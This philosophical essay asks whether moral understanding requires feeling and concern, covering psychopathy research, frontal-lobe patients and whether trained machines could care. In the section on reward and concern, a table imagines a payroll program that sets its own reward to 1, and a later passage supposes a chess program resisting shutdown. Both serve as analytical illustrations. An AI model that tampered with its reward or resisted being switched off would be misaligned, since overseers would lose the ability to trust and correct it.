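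Attention alone doesn't take much understanding, however. Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, argues that selecting something in order to act is sufficient for attending to it. By that standard, a rat attends to a lever. *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) distinguishes attending to the morally important features of a situation from having a perception with moral content. It recommends the attentional view, partly because the evidence for it is stronger. But a blackmailer looking at time sheets might notice everything a wise person would, just as quickly, and take it as a reason to ask for money. So wisdom must also involve taking the features as reasons for the right things, which Vigani's construals are supposed to explain.

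### Being able to say why

Burnyeat's boy still lacks "the because". The philosopher Alison Hills gives a detailed account of what having it involves in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She holds that understanding why something is right or wrong consists in a set of abilities. Applied to the watch, they come to roughly this. If the woman understands why accepting it would be wrong, then in suitable circumstances she can:

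- follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that it would be wrong from the fact that he is paying her to hide a theft of wages;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason in another case;
- give the right reason, if someone tells her that accepting it would be wrong;
- give the right reason in a similar case.

Merely taking her sister's word for it would require none of these abilities.

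If her recoil from the watch is purely trained, she will do worst at explaining it. The recoil might be perfectly reliable, but like many of the people who condemned Julie and Mark, she might have nothing to say except that it feels wrong. She could memorize the sentence "He is buying your silence", but Hills requires her to be able to put the reason in her own words. This may seem unfair to good but inarticulate people, whom Roberts and McDowell both want to allow for. Perhaps such a person could show understanding by asking the right question, such as whether he would have given her anything if she hadn't seen the time sheets.

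Trained responses do much better with new cases. If the employer offered to find her son a job instead of giving her a watch, a well-trained network could place the offer near other bribes and classify it correctly. With enough varied training, she might also respond correctly if a colleague gave her chocolates to keep quiet about a retirement party, which involves a present and a secret but cheats nobody. But Hills also requires the woman to draw the right verdict *from* the reason. If the employer threatened to cut her hours unless she kept quiet, she might recoil simply because threats are nasty, and never notice that he was again trying to make her help hide the theft.

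Hills's list doesn't separately mention noticing when a reason no longer applies, but it's hard to see how someone could reason from the theft and not notice if there hadn't been one. Suppose a payroll program had made the errors, and the employer had already repaid the missing wages and told everyone before he gave the woman the watch. He can't have been buying her silence, so her reason for refusing no longer applies. If she understood that reason, she should drop her objection, although she may still feel uneasy about the box for a week. The studies of Francis West show that quick feelings can sometimes change in this way, but they can also fail to, as they did when researchers swapped the names of two groups.

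If her objection disappears when the theft does, that isn't enough to show that she is responding to the theft, because her objection might also disappear when the employer smiles at her. One could test this by changing one thing at a time. Her objection should survive a smile, a cheaper watch or a nicer box, and disappear when the theft does. A trained response could in principle pass all of these tests. If it did, there would be much less reason to call it a mere recoil, since it would change with the reason and little else, but she would still have to be able to explain her objection.

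Hills's account therefore rules out bare links as moral understanding, but it doesn't rule out acquiring that understanding by association. Her list consists of abilities and doesn't specify how people have to acquire them. It also doesn't mention feelings, so Roberts's student, who can sort just acts from unjust ones without finding any of them deplorable, might have every ability on it.

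## Whether understanding value requires feeling and concern

Suppose Roberts's student takes a job in the same office as the woman with the watch. She tells him what happened. He agrees at once that the watch was a bribe, explains in his own words why keeping it would have helped her employer cheat her colleague, and adds that a promotion would have been just as bad. But nothing about the story bothers him, and he isn't hiding his feelings.

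A construal theorist thinks the student has missed something in the story itself. Roberts holds that a person perceives how much a wrong matters in light of her concerns, and the student isn't concerned about the colleague or about fair dealing. He is like a man who has studied comedy for years but has never been amused. Most people would say that this man doesn't get the jokes, even though he knows which ones will make people laugh, can explain how the timing works, and might edit a good joke book.

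A rationalist, who thinks people can work out right and wrong by reasoning alone, would instead compare the student to a retired chess player. The player may no longer care who wins, but he can explain why a move was a blunder as well as he ever could, and we would still say he understands chess. On this view, the student likewise understands the bribe perfectly well but doesn't care about it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that moral philosophers used to discuss such a person as "the amoralist," who knows the moral rules but doesn't subscribe to them.

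These comparisons don't settle much, since the dispute is over whether wrongs are more like jokes or blunders. The two sides may also just be disagreeing about what "appreciate" means. If appreciating a wrong just means being moved by it, the student fails to appreciate it by definition, and the rationalist can agree. The construal theorist needs to show that the student's indifference makes him worse at something besides feeling.

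People might need feeling to acquire moral concepts, to apply them to new cases, or to act on their conclusions, and they could need it for one of these without needing it for the others. A woman who goes blind at forty still knows what red looks like, though she might never have learned it without seeing. A smoker can explain to her children exactly why they shouldn't start, and still smoke herself.

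The accounts differ over what feeling is needed for. For the simplest associationist, a moral concept is little more than a learned aversion, so someone without feelings should either be unable to acquire moral concepts, apply them and act on them, or have to rely on other people's labels. A Humean who links feelings to whole thoughts can say that the thoughts classify acts, and that feelings are needed for approval and action. Roberts holds that a person needs concern to see that a wrong matters and to respond to it. He concedes that the student classifies acts correctly, so correct classification is no evidence against his account. The rationalist can accept that feelings help people learn and act, and denies only that understanding requires them.

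### Hitting and pyjamas

Psychologists have looked for real people like the student among psychopaths, who typically lack empathy and guilt. One common test measures whether they can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. A researcher describes a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair is still wrong.

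In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. He expected the psychopaths to treat moral wrongs as mere breaches of convention, and his reasoning fits an associationist account. Most children find another child's crying unpleasant. After a few fights, they find the thought of hitting someone unpleasant too. The victim would cry even if the teacher allowed hitting, so hitting seems wrong whatever the teacher says. A child who doesn't mind the crying would learn only that hitting is against the rules. Blair later argued more generally that psychopathy impairs decisions based on reinforcement, including moral decisions.

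The psychopaths tended to miss the distinction by treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs, which Blair had not expected. On this view, wearing pyjamas to a restaurant would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it. Blair suggested that the men answered this way because they were in custody and wanted to seem reformed. The psychopaths also mentioned the victims' welfare less often when explaining their answers. This may be the more important result, because Hills counts giving the right reason as part of moral understanding.

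In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of misdeeds and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules. This was meant to stop prisoners from trying to make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the list.

Levy objects that this changed the question. The prisoners now had to say what most people would think was wrong, rather than what they themselves thought. An anthropologist living in a foreign community could report what its members think is wrong without sharing any of their beliefs. Levy also points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' scores, and that men who scored high on the emotional side of psychopathy did do worse.

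This is a good objection, but Blair's original conclusion still doesn't follow, because men who call everything wrong in the hope of early release haven't revealed what they think either. Levy also cites Dolan and Fullam's study of adolescent offenders, in which those with strong psychopathic traits could tell moral misdeeds from conventional ones, but couldn't reliably do so by asking whether an authority could permit them.

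At most, these experiments concern applying moral concepts. They can't show whether people need feeling to acquire those concepts, because every prisoner had spent decades among people with ordinary feelings and could have learned moral labels from them. A community made up entirely of psychopaths might never have had such labels. The experiments also show little about acting, because the prisoners only had to sort a list.

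Levy's argument is also a problem for the rationalist. Nobody can know that something is wrong without believing it. Levy predicts that, once psychopaths have nothing to gain from making a good impression, they will deny that some moral rules bind them. If so, they aren't examples of people who understand but don't care, because they don't believe what they are supposed to understand. The student is different, since he sincerely agrees that the watch was a bribe and that keeping it would have been wrong.

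Researchers can separate people's own moral standards from their understanding of society's by asking about both. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The study suggested that psychopathy is connected with both people's own standards and their understanding of society's.

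### Knowing and not caring

Rationalists' favourite evidence comes from Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 dilemmas, including the trolley cases, to 14 psychopaths, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were more willing to harm someone from a distance than with their own hands, and their answers didn't differ significantly between groups. The psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly during a stressful test, unlike the other men's, so their emotional flatness seems to have been real. Cima and colleagues conclude that people don't need emotion to judge moral dilemmas.

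This conclusion is too strong for a study of 14 psychopaths. Eleven of the dilemmas involved harming one person to benefit others, and in four of these the psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the other groups, by 20 to 40%. With so few men, differences of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The wording of the question is also a problem, because Cima and colleagues asked "Would you" do it, which is about action. A man who knows right from wrong but doesn't care should give unusual answers to that question, unless he is telling the researchers what they want to hear.

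In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students were asked whether they would harm someone for a greater benefit and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits, particularly emotional ones, were more likely to say that they would do it, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. Rationalists should expect this result, which suggests that feeling matters more for acting than for applying moral concepts. But the students only filled in a questionnaire, so the study did not test how they would actually act.

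Larger collections of evidence show small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. This may be an overestimate, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The analysis covered dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, but not Blair's task.

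An unusual answer to a dilemma isn't clearly a mistake, however. Greene agrees with people who would push the man off the footbridge, and doesn't think this answer shows a misunderstanding. Tests of moral reasoning are more useful because people taking them judge which *reasons* matter, for instance when a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Overall, psychopathy was not significantly related to scores on these tests. But on one common way of scoring them, more psychopathic people gave less weight to general moral principles (r = −0.22, from five samples).

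The differences are somewhat clearer when researchers ask people what they consider important. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, questioned 222 male offenders. The more psychopathic men gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to loyalty, authority or purity. *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (2018) reports that, among 121 students and 205 local residents, people with more psychopathic traits were similarly less concerned about harm and justice but showed no deficit in moral judgment.

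People similar to the student seem to exist, though most are probably milder cases. A rationalist will say they judge correctly and care less. Roberts can say that this is what he meant by failing to appreciate moral import. The questionnaires can't show which side is right, because the two sides agree about what these people can do and disagree about whether to call it understanding.

Interviews with psychopaths suggest that some of them lack understanding as well as concern. Levy quotes a rapist who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear, because he had been scared himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". If he meant it, he was both indifferent to what he did to them and wrong about it. Feeling can therefore supply information. He could have learned from other people that fear is usually awful, but he would have had to take their word for it.

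Levy thinks another part of the problem is a failure of imagination. One psychopath said that the man he had murdered had learned a hard lesson about life, as though the victim could still benefit from it. Another planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, but had no qualifications for any of them. Levy suggests that some psychopaths can't properly imagine their own futures, and so don't grasp that other people have plans that a crime can ruin. This is speculative, and Levy restricts it to psychopaths who function badly. If he is right, though, a person could lack moral understanding for reasons that aren't mainly about feeling.

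The term "psychopath" may also cover too many different kinds of people. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, found that particular components of psychopathy were meaningfully connected with moral decisions, but total psychopathy scores were not.

### Elliot's choices

Brain damage allows a different comparison, because some people lose much of their feeling as adults, after an ordinary upbringing. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a successful businessman until a tumour damaged the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory. He could think of several ways to handle an awkward social situation, predict the consequences of each, and reason normally about moral dilemmas. But he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He was aware that subjects that had once moved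 him no longer did.

Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option that has turned out badly before, her body reacts as it did then, only more weakly, or her brain simulates the reaction. The unpleasant feeling marks the option as bad, and she drops it without working through the details. Elliot had no such markers, so he could go on comparing options indefinitely or settle on a terrible one. This is an associationist theory of good sense, and it resembles Railton's account of the lawyer's unease.

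Damasio's group tested it with a card game in which players draw from four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so players lose $250 per ten cards on average. Cards in the other two decks pay only $50, but the penalties total $250, so players gain $250 per ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks. In a 1997 study, they began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and started to avoid the bad decks before they could say why. Patients with damage like Elliot's did not sweat before these draws and kept choosing badly, even though some of them could eventually say which decks were bad.

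In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim about healthy players. They questioned players more carefully during the game and found that those who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. Players described the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. So the game doesn't show that feelings guide people before they know anything.

In the usual game, the bad decks look excellent at first because their penalties start late, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. Their trouble may therefore come more from difficulty changing a learned preference than from a lack of warning feelings.

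These criticisms do not explain Elliot's ruined life. Some patients could identify the bad decks and still drew from them, which remains good evidence that people can know which choice is better without acting on it. It is weaker evidence that *feeling* connects knowledge to action, since the patients' brain damage affects more than feeling. The evidence also concerns choices about money, and someone may gamble foolishly without being any less kind.

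Cima and colleagues explain that adults with this damage give mostly normal answers to moral dilemmas. The exceptions are cases like the footbridge, where the patients approve of the harm more often than other people do. Feeling therefore seems to affect how people apply moral concepts in a narrow range of cases, though Greene might say that the patients' judgments have improved.

### Learning without feeling

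If people need feeling mainly to *acquire* moral concepts, then frontal damage in infancy should be worse than frontal damage in adulthood. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two young adults who had such damage before they were sixteen months old. Like Elliot, they had normal basic mental abilities but behaved disastrously. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the early damage had kept them from learning moral rules and complex conventions.

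Two people is a very small sample, but a larger 2014 comparison by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues supports the idea. People whose brain damage dated from childhood or adolescence were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

Cases of early frontal damage are the best evidence that moral understanding depends on feeling at some stage. They fit the views of Mill and Blair, who think children learn to value things through pleasure and distress, and that of Roberts if children form their concerns in the same way. But early frontal damage also makes it harder for children to learn from punishment, control impulses and keep friends, so they may miss much of the practice that other children learn from. A rationalist could say that these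 children lacked moral lessons, and that feeling matters only because it gets children to pay attention to such lessons.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton argues that adults too can learn morality through feeling. Hutton uses Richard Werner's example of Fred, a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce. After much thought, Fred has decided that slavery's benefits would justify it in rare cases. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about American slavery, and gives up his theory, though he has heard no new argument and had already considered slavery's consequences. Hutton thinks Fred wouldn't have had the experience that changed his mind if he had watched without emotion, but could have had it through the emotions even without the sights and sounds. Hutton concludes that moral experience consists of emotion.

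The example convincingly describes how people change their minds, but it's less clear that emotion alone changed Fred's. *Roots* also gave him particular people to think about, and a viewer who imagined their lives just as vividly might have changed his mind without tears. Fred also presumably still understands what is wrong with slavery if he thinks about it ten years later and feels nothing in particular. Hutton is largely neutral about what emotions are, so the argument doesn't favour Roberts over Hume.

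### Numbness and indifference

Psychopaths and Elliot can both seem cold, but for different reasons. A psychopath has feelings and concerns, though few of them are for other people. He may be furious, for example, when somebody cheats *him*. Someone with brain damage like Elliot's may lose much of the feeling but keep some of the concern.

Suppose the woman with the watch hears about the time sheets while she is numb from grief. She feels no indignation but reports her employer anyway, because her colleague needs the wages. It would be strange to say that she has stopped understanding why the bribe was wrong, or that she doesn't care. Roberts can agree, because he allows for emotions that people don't feel and treats concerns as lasting. So his account depends much more on concern than on any particular feeling. An associationist who explains valuing by present pleasure and displeasure will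 have more trouble explaining her case than one who, like Skinner, looks at what she is disposed to do.

The rationalist can still ask what her concern adds to her *understanding*, as opposed to her conduct. Roberts's best answer is probably that concern helps people notice wrongs. In nearly all of these experiments, a researcher picked out a possible wrong, described it in a few sentences and asked about it. The student does well when asked in this way. In the office, nobody would ask him about the time sheets, and he might file them for years without wondering about them. Concern doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a wrong, since the woman does care and had also seen the time sheets but thought little of it. To test whether concern helps, researchers would have to leave the wrong unmentioned and see who notices it.

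## Whether a trained machine could meet the requirements

The student can explain why the watch was a bribe, but he might never have noticed that on his own. Suppose the company replaces him with a computer system. Engineers have trained it to predict text and then rewarded it for good answers, and when someone asks about the watch, it explains the bribe as well as he did. It isn't obvious whether the system understands its own explanation.

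Roberts and Pelser wrote about people, but the account in *Emotions, Character, and Associationist Psychology* suggests what to look for. On that account, a machine would seem to need four things:

- **Concepts that organize a situation.** It must be able to represent that the employer gave the woman the watch *so that* she would keep quiet.
- **Concerns of its own.** Something has to matter to it, such as the colleague's wages.
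- **Import that appears without an inference each time.** The bribe should strike it as bad, much as the glance at the party struck the jealous husband as a slight.
- **The ability to assess its own responses.** It must sometimes recognize that a response is misleading, as Dr Losberne did after kicking the door.

Self-assessment is part of wisdom, not of emotion as such, so a machine without it could still have construals. But the machine might be as rash as Losberne.

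### What training leaves behind

One argument would rule out machines at the very start, because it denies that they could have the concepts:

1. Engineers train the machine by prediction or reward.
2. Such training responds only to correlations, among words or between acts and rewards.
3. So the machine stores only correlations.
4. A construal has places for a giver, a gift and a purpose, which a set of correlations lacks.
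5. So the machine can't construe anything.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds "no a priori reason" why a particular type of learning couldn't produce any type of structure.

Someone who knows only that a network learned by prediction can't tell what it has stored. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million such sums, and the engineers train it on 10,000 of them. The network could store those answers one by one, or it could store a method of adding in columns and carrying. Either would reduce its prediction error in training, but only the method would work for the other 990,000 sums. To find out which the network had stored, the engineers would have to test it on new sums or look inside it.

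The same may be true of moral concepts. A story in which Audrey wronged Max usually continues differently from one in which Max wronged Audrey, so a system that keeps track of who wronged whom should predict stories better. Training could therefore produce the structure, though this doesn't show that any particular system has it.

The argument needs another premise. One candidate is that the machine can store only what Jerry Fodor called bare-boned associations, whose strength depends on how often two things have occurred together. Step 3 would then follow, but someone would have to show that the machine in question is designed this way. Another candidate is direct evidence that the structure is missing, for example if the system keeps confusing the person who gave a bribe with the person who took it. That would be good evidence about that system but weak evidence about its successors.

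The third worry is that a system trained only on words has never dealt with wages or watches, so its concepts aren't about them. This worry is serious, but it has little to do with correlation, and it would be less pressing for a system that actually ran the payroll. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys the wider dispute about whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in anything like the way people do.

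### Noticing and doubting

Roberts's requirement that import appear without inference rules out only first perceiving something neutral and then adding its meaning. It does not exclude computers merely because they do everything by calculation, since a person's visual system also does a lot of processing before she sees a face.

One office system might finish reading each email and then run through a checklist: is anyone giving a present, does he want something for it, and is someone losing money? Another might be drafting the woman's thank-you letter when it comes across the time sheets. Although nobody asked it to look for a wrong, it stops drafting, looks up her colleague's pay and starts to treat the employer's earlier messages as evidence. The second system is much closer to construing the watch as a bribe, though a system that ran its checklist often enough might be hard to tell from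 it.

Perceptions can also persist when a person knows better, as with the fear of flying. If a machine had construals, one might expect it to go on treating the employer with suspicion for a while after concluding that the watch was innocent. But an ordinary programming error could produce much the same behavior.

Self-assessment requires more than a confidence score. A system that assigns a 60% probability to the watch being a bribe may be unable to identify what is wrong with its reasons. Like Losberne, it would have to work out which part of its response to trust. If the office system found that it flags every present from a manager to a junior employee, it should put less weight on the flag but still check the time sheets.

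Because the check comes from the same training as the response, bad training could spoil both, but people have the same problem. Noticing and self-assessment seem possible for a machine in principle. The remaining question is whether a machine could have concern.

### Reward and concern

A reward in training is just a number that determines how the training procedure changes the system, so it can be misleading to say, as engineers often do, that the system "wants" reward.

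Suppose engineers train a payroll program that can either correct an underpayment or leave it. The reward is 1 if the ledger then shows that the worker has her full pay, and 0 otherwise. With practice, the value the program stores for correcting errors rises towards 1, while the value for leaving them stays at 0. The engineers then switch off both the reward and the learning. The program goes on correcting errors because its stored values are unchanged. It isn't pursuing reward, since there no longer is any, and it may never have represented the reward.

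But it doesn't obviously care about the workers either. In training, whenever the ledger recorded a worker as paid, she had her money. Consider three more sophisticated programs, each of which can predict the consequences of its acts. They behave identically in training but value different things. Then a bank fault leaves a worker without her money, although the ledger records her as paid. Each program could send her a cheque, at a cost of 0.2. Later, while the reward is still running, each finds that it could set its own reward to 1 without paying anybody, at a cost of 0.1.

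| What the program values at 1 | Value of sending the cheque | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger entry | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| The worker having her money | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| The reward | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

Only the second program sends the cheque, and only the third tampers. Their training records are the same, so the reward the engineers chose doesn't determine what a program ends up valuing. Rewarding a system for paying workers therefore doesn't show that it cares about them, or that it can care only about reward.

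*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) places methods of giving machines values on a continuum, from rules that people write by hand to values that a system learns entirely from data, and recommends mixing the two. One method is to build morality into an intrinsic reward. "Intrinsic" means that the reward comes from inside the agent's own program, not that the agent values good conduct for its own sake.

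Even the program that sends the cheque has, at best, a tiny fragment of concern for the worker. It would do nothing if she broke her leg on the office stairs, whereas someone who cared about her would mind about the leg as well as the money.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, retells one of his examples. A friend of his had a white rat that usually followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly let down her jeans and took it out, and the passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting that a person is simple, others stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator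 has to understand that the friend was embarrassed. Haugeland thought this takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

Haugeland wrote that machines lack personality "at present", and didn't claim to have proved that they could never care. In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he contrasts his position with John Searle's. Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for meaning, whereas Haugeland had observed that the early language programs didn't work and had tried to explain why.

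*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that Haugeland hasn't shown that a system must simulate this kind of personal involvement to understand it. Even if it must, simulating something doesn't require having it, as when a brave novelist works out what a coward would do. Haugeland could answer that the novelist has at least been frightened, while a machine has no such experience to draw on.

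Language programs are now far better than the ones Haugeland criticized, but *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), by Joseph Lemelin, still defends him. Lemelin grants that current models cope with ambiguity and common sense, sometimes as well as people do. But he argues that caring transforms every other ability, rather than being one more part to add to a system that already works. In his view, a person who reads a letter and a model that processes it therefore aren't exercising the same ability, even if they give the same answers. He accepts that flying can be the same ability in birds and aeroplanes, although aeroplanes don't flap their wings, but he thinks understanding can't be the same in someone who cares and something that doesn't.

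Lemelin connects caring with responsibility. A biologist who takes responsibility for her work must be ready to give up the whole framework of her field if it fails, even though her sense of who she is depends on it. He thinks language models have nothing comparable at stake.

This requires more than the construal account does. For Roberts, a concern can be about somebody else. The woman's indignation rests partly on her concern for her colleague's wages, and she can mind that someone stole them without thinking about herself. Embarrassment, guilt and gratitude do require thinking about oneself. A guilty person has to think that *she* did it, and a grateful one that someone helped *her*. So on the construal account, some emotions require the sense of self that Haugeland demands, but not all moral concern does. Lemelin also largely assumes that current models don't care. That was a safe assumption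 about the programs of 1979, but it now needs an argument.

### Remorse and pain

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man whose father is in a coma. With aggressive treatment, the father would probably live another ten years, but his quality of life would be reduced. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. The son doesn't know what to do, so he consults an app that engineers have trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

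Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning, although using an app to work out the cost of a mortgage would be fine. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. If the son chooses badly, the remorse will be his. A machine's decisions aren't decisions *for it* in this way, because it makes no sense to suppose that guilt could blight its life.

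Sparrow also argues that moral advice gets its authority from the adviser's life and from how she speaks. A machine has no life that could show it knows what is at stake, and no face or body that could show whether its advice is serious or glib. We couldn't tell wise machines from foolish ones, so Sparrow thinks neither word applies to them.

The son does seem shallow, but he would be just as shallow if he had left the decision to the wisest doctor in the hospital and slept just as well, so the example is little evidence about whether the app understands. A face doesn't seem necessary either, since people take advice from the letters of the dead. Sparrow can reply that the dead once had lives, but then the life matters, and a face is only evidence of it. His argument depends on a view he takes from Wittgenstein, that it makes sense to speak of real remorse only where people could tell it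 from a sham. Someone who rejects that view will think Sparrow has shown how hard it would be to *know* that a machine understood, not that a machine couldn't understand.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a moral agent must be able to feel. A moral zombie, an imaginary creature that acts exactly as people do but has no experiences, therefore couldn't be one, and Véliz argues that algorithms are partly like it. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. An algorithm's values would be a list of items with numerical weights. Because it can't grasp suffering, its designers would have to give it a substitute, such as a rule against making people cry, which would wrongly count against vaccinating children who cry at injections.

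The foot example is the most persuasive part of this. Like the rapist who thought that fear was not unpleasant, a machine that has never felt anything may lack information about how bad some experiences are. The vaccination example is weaker, because a nurse who can feel pain might also put off vaccinating a child if she hated the sound of crying. Her problem is that she minds the wrong thing, as the program that values ledger entries does.

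Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour, because having felt some pain is enough. It is less clear how much pain a person must have felt to see what is wrong with stealing wages, though presumably they have to understand what the money was for.

Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, they will excuse the designers. That is a good reason to keep holding designers responsible, but it isn't evidence about what a machine understands, since a company can be responsible for what its clerk does regardless of how well the clerk understands it.

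### Concern as a pattern

Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, can answer that Haugeland and Véliz are mistaken about what concern is. On the functionalist view, caring about the colleague's wages means noticing when they are short, trying another way of paying them when the first fails, giving up other things for them, and stopping once somebody else has paid. The pattern has to hold across many situations and over time. A system that does all this when instructed to, and the reverse when its instructions change, is more like an actor than someone who cares.

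This view helps Roberts because it describes caring without mentioning emotions, as his account must. But nothing in the pattern excludes machines. If Roberts instead defines concerns as dispositions to have emotions, nobody can find out whether a machine has concerns without first finding out whether it has emotions.

The fact that designers chose a machine's concerns doesn't settle whether they are its own, though some critics will say that they couldn't be. Véliz makes a point similar to the critics' when she says that algorithms need somebody else to set their goals. But children get many of their concerns from their parents, and presumably others from evolution, and those concerns are still their own.

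Railton has extended his account of moral learning to artificial systems. He doesn't mention a biological body in his standards for such learning, but one of them requires learners to be concerned with harm and benefit in themselves. He therefore also needs to explain what that concern would be in a machine.

The philosopher Julia Haas proposes studying the question with "moral gridworlds", simple simulated environments in which an agent learns to respond to moral considerations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* explains that if the evidence shows that minds are evaluative by nature, researchers can revisit the old assumption about whether artificial agents can have moral cognition. In one gridworld, the agent learns to balance profit against fairness in a game where one player proposes how to divide some money. If the other player refuses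 the offer, neither gets anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent values each dollar at 1 and subtracts 0.8 for every dollar by which an offer falls short of half. An offer of $4 out of $10 is worth 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the agent accepts it. An offer of $2 is worth 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so it refuses and takes nothing, as people sometimes do. But if the other player had done four-fifths of the work that earned the money, $2 might be fair, and this agent would still refuse it. The agent has something like a concern for equal shares, but no concept of what anyone deserves. Haas accepts that the game seems to track fairness without explaining it.

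Reinecke, Kunesch and colleagues (2023), who include Haas, propose a test of motives. An agent that helps for moral reasons should keep helping as it has to give up more to do so. Suppose helping gives someone else 3 units. An agent that counts other people's gains double should help until it has to give up 6 units, whereas one that helps only because it expects 2 units in return should stop at 2. The researchers applied the test to agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, a version of the study, reports helping behaviour in agents whose reward included other-regarding preferences.

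Such a test can distinguish kindness from a simple bargain but not from everything else, because a miser will also put up with a great deal, and a rat that presses a lever out of habit may keep pressing despite some sacrifice. The researchers used agents that can adapt when the sacrifice changes, which makes habit a less likely explanation. Combining increasing sacrifices with something like the bank fault could help show what the agent is making them for.

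### Bodies, survival and consciousness

The construal account doesn't obviously require a living body, a stake in one's own survival, or consciousness. People who deny that machines could care often say that caring requires one or more of these.

Véliz thinks a machine would probably need a body like ours to feel, because racing hearts and goose bumps are part of how people feel things. This fits Prinz's theory of emotion but not Roberts's, so a construal theorist who demands a body is adding a requirement to the theory. Masi (2024) suggests in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that having a body may not be enough.

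The requirement that a machine have a stake in its own survival is easier to reject. A woman with a week to live has almost no stake in her own survival, but she may care intensely about what happens to her children. Lemelin doesn't require a drive for biological self-preservation either. A chess program that resisted being switched off so that it could go on playing would have a sort of stake in survival, but it would be no closer to understanding a bribe. The construal account does imply that a machine that didn't care what happened to it couldn't fear for itself, but such a machine could still be indignant about someone else's wages.

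Consciousness is the hardest of the three requirements. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) defines functional understanding of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert. That definition makes consciousness irrelevant, but it is hard to apply to morality, since Sparrow, for one, denies that there are any ethical experts. Much of the dispute is about whether the definition of "understand" should include consciousness.

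Véliz describes her view as Humean, and a Humean has a reason to require consciousness. If an emotion is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, then something that feels nothing has no emotions. Roberts's position is less clear. He allows for emotions that people don't feel, which suggests that a construal needn't be conscious. But he also calls construals perceptions, and presumably nothing can *look* like a slight to a machine that has no experiences. Unfelt anger doesn't settle whether such a machine could have construals, because the angry person is conscious and could come to feel the anger.

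## What tests of language models show

Nobody has a test for whether a machine feels anything, but researchers can test some of the other requirements for moral understanding. If a language model has concepts that organize a situation, its verdict on the watch should change when the employer's purpose changes, even if the description differs by only a word, but not when the same story is reworded. A system that had only linked words to approval and disapproval would tend to do the opposite.

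Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, say that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully prepared scenarios. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model could match human judgments without moral competence, so a match is fairly weak evidence of moral understanding.

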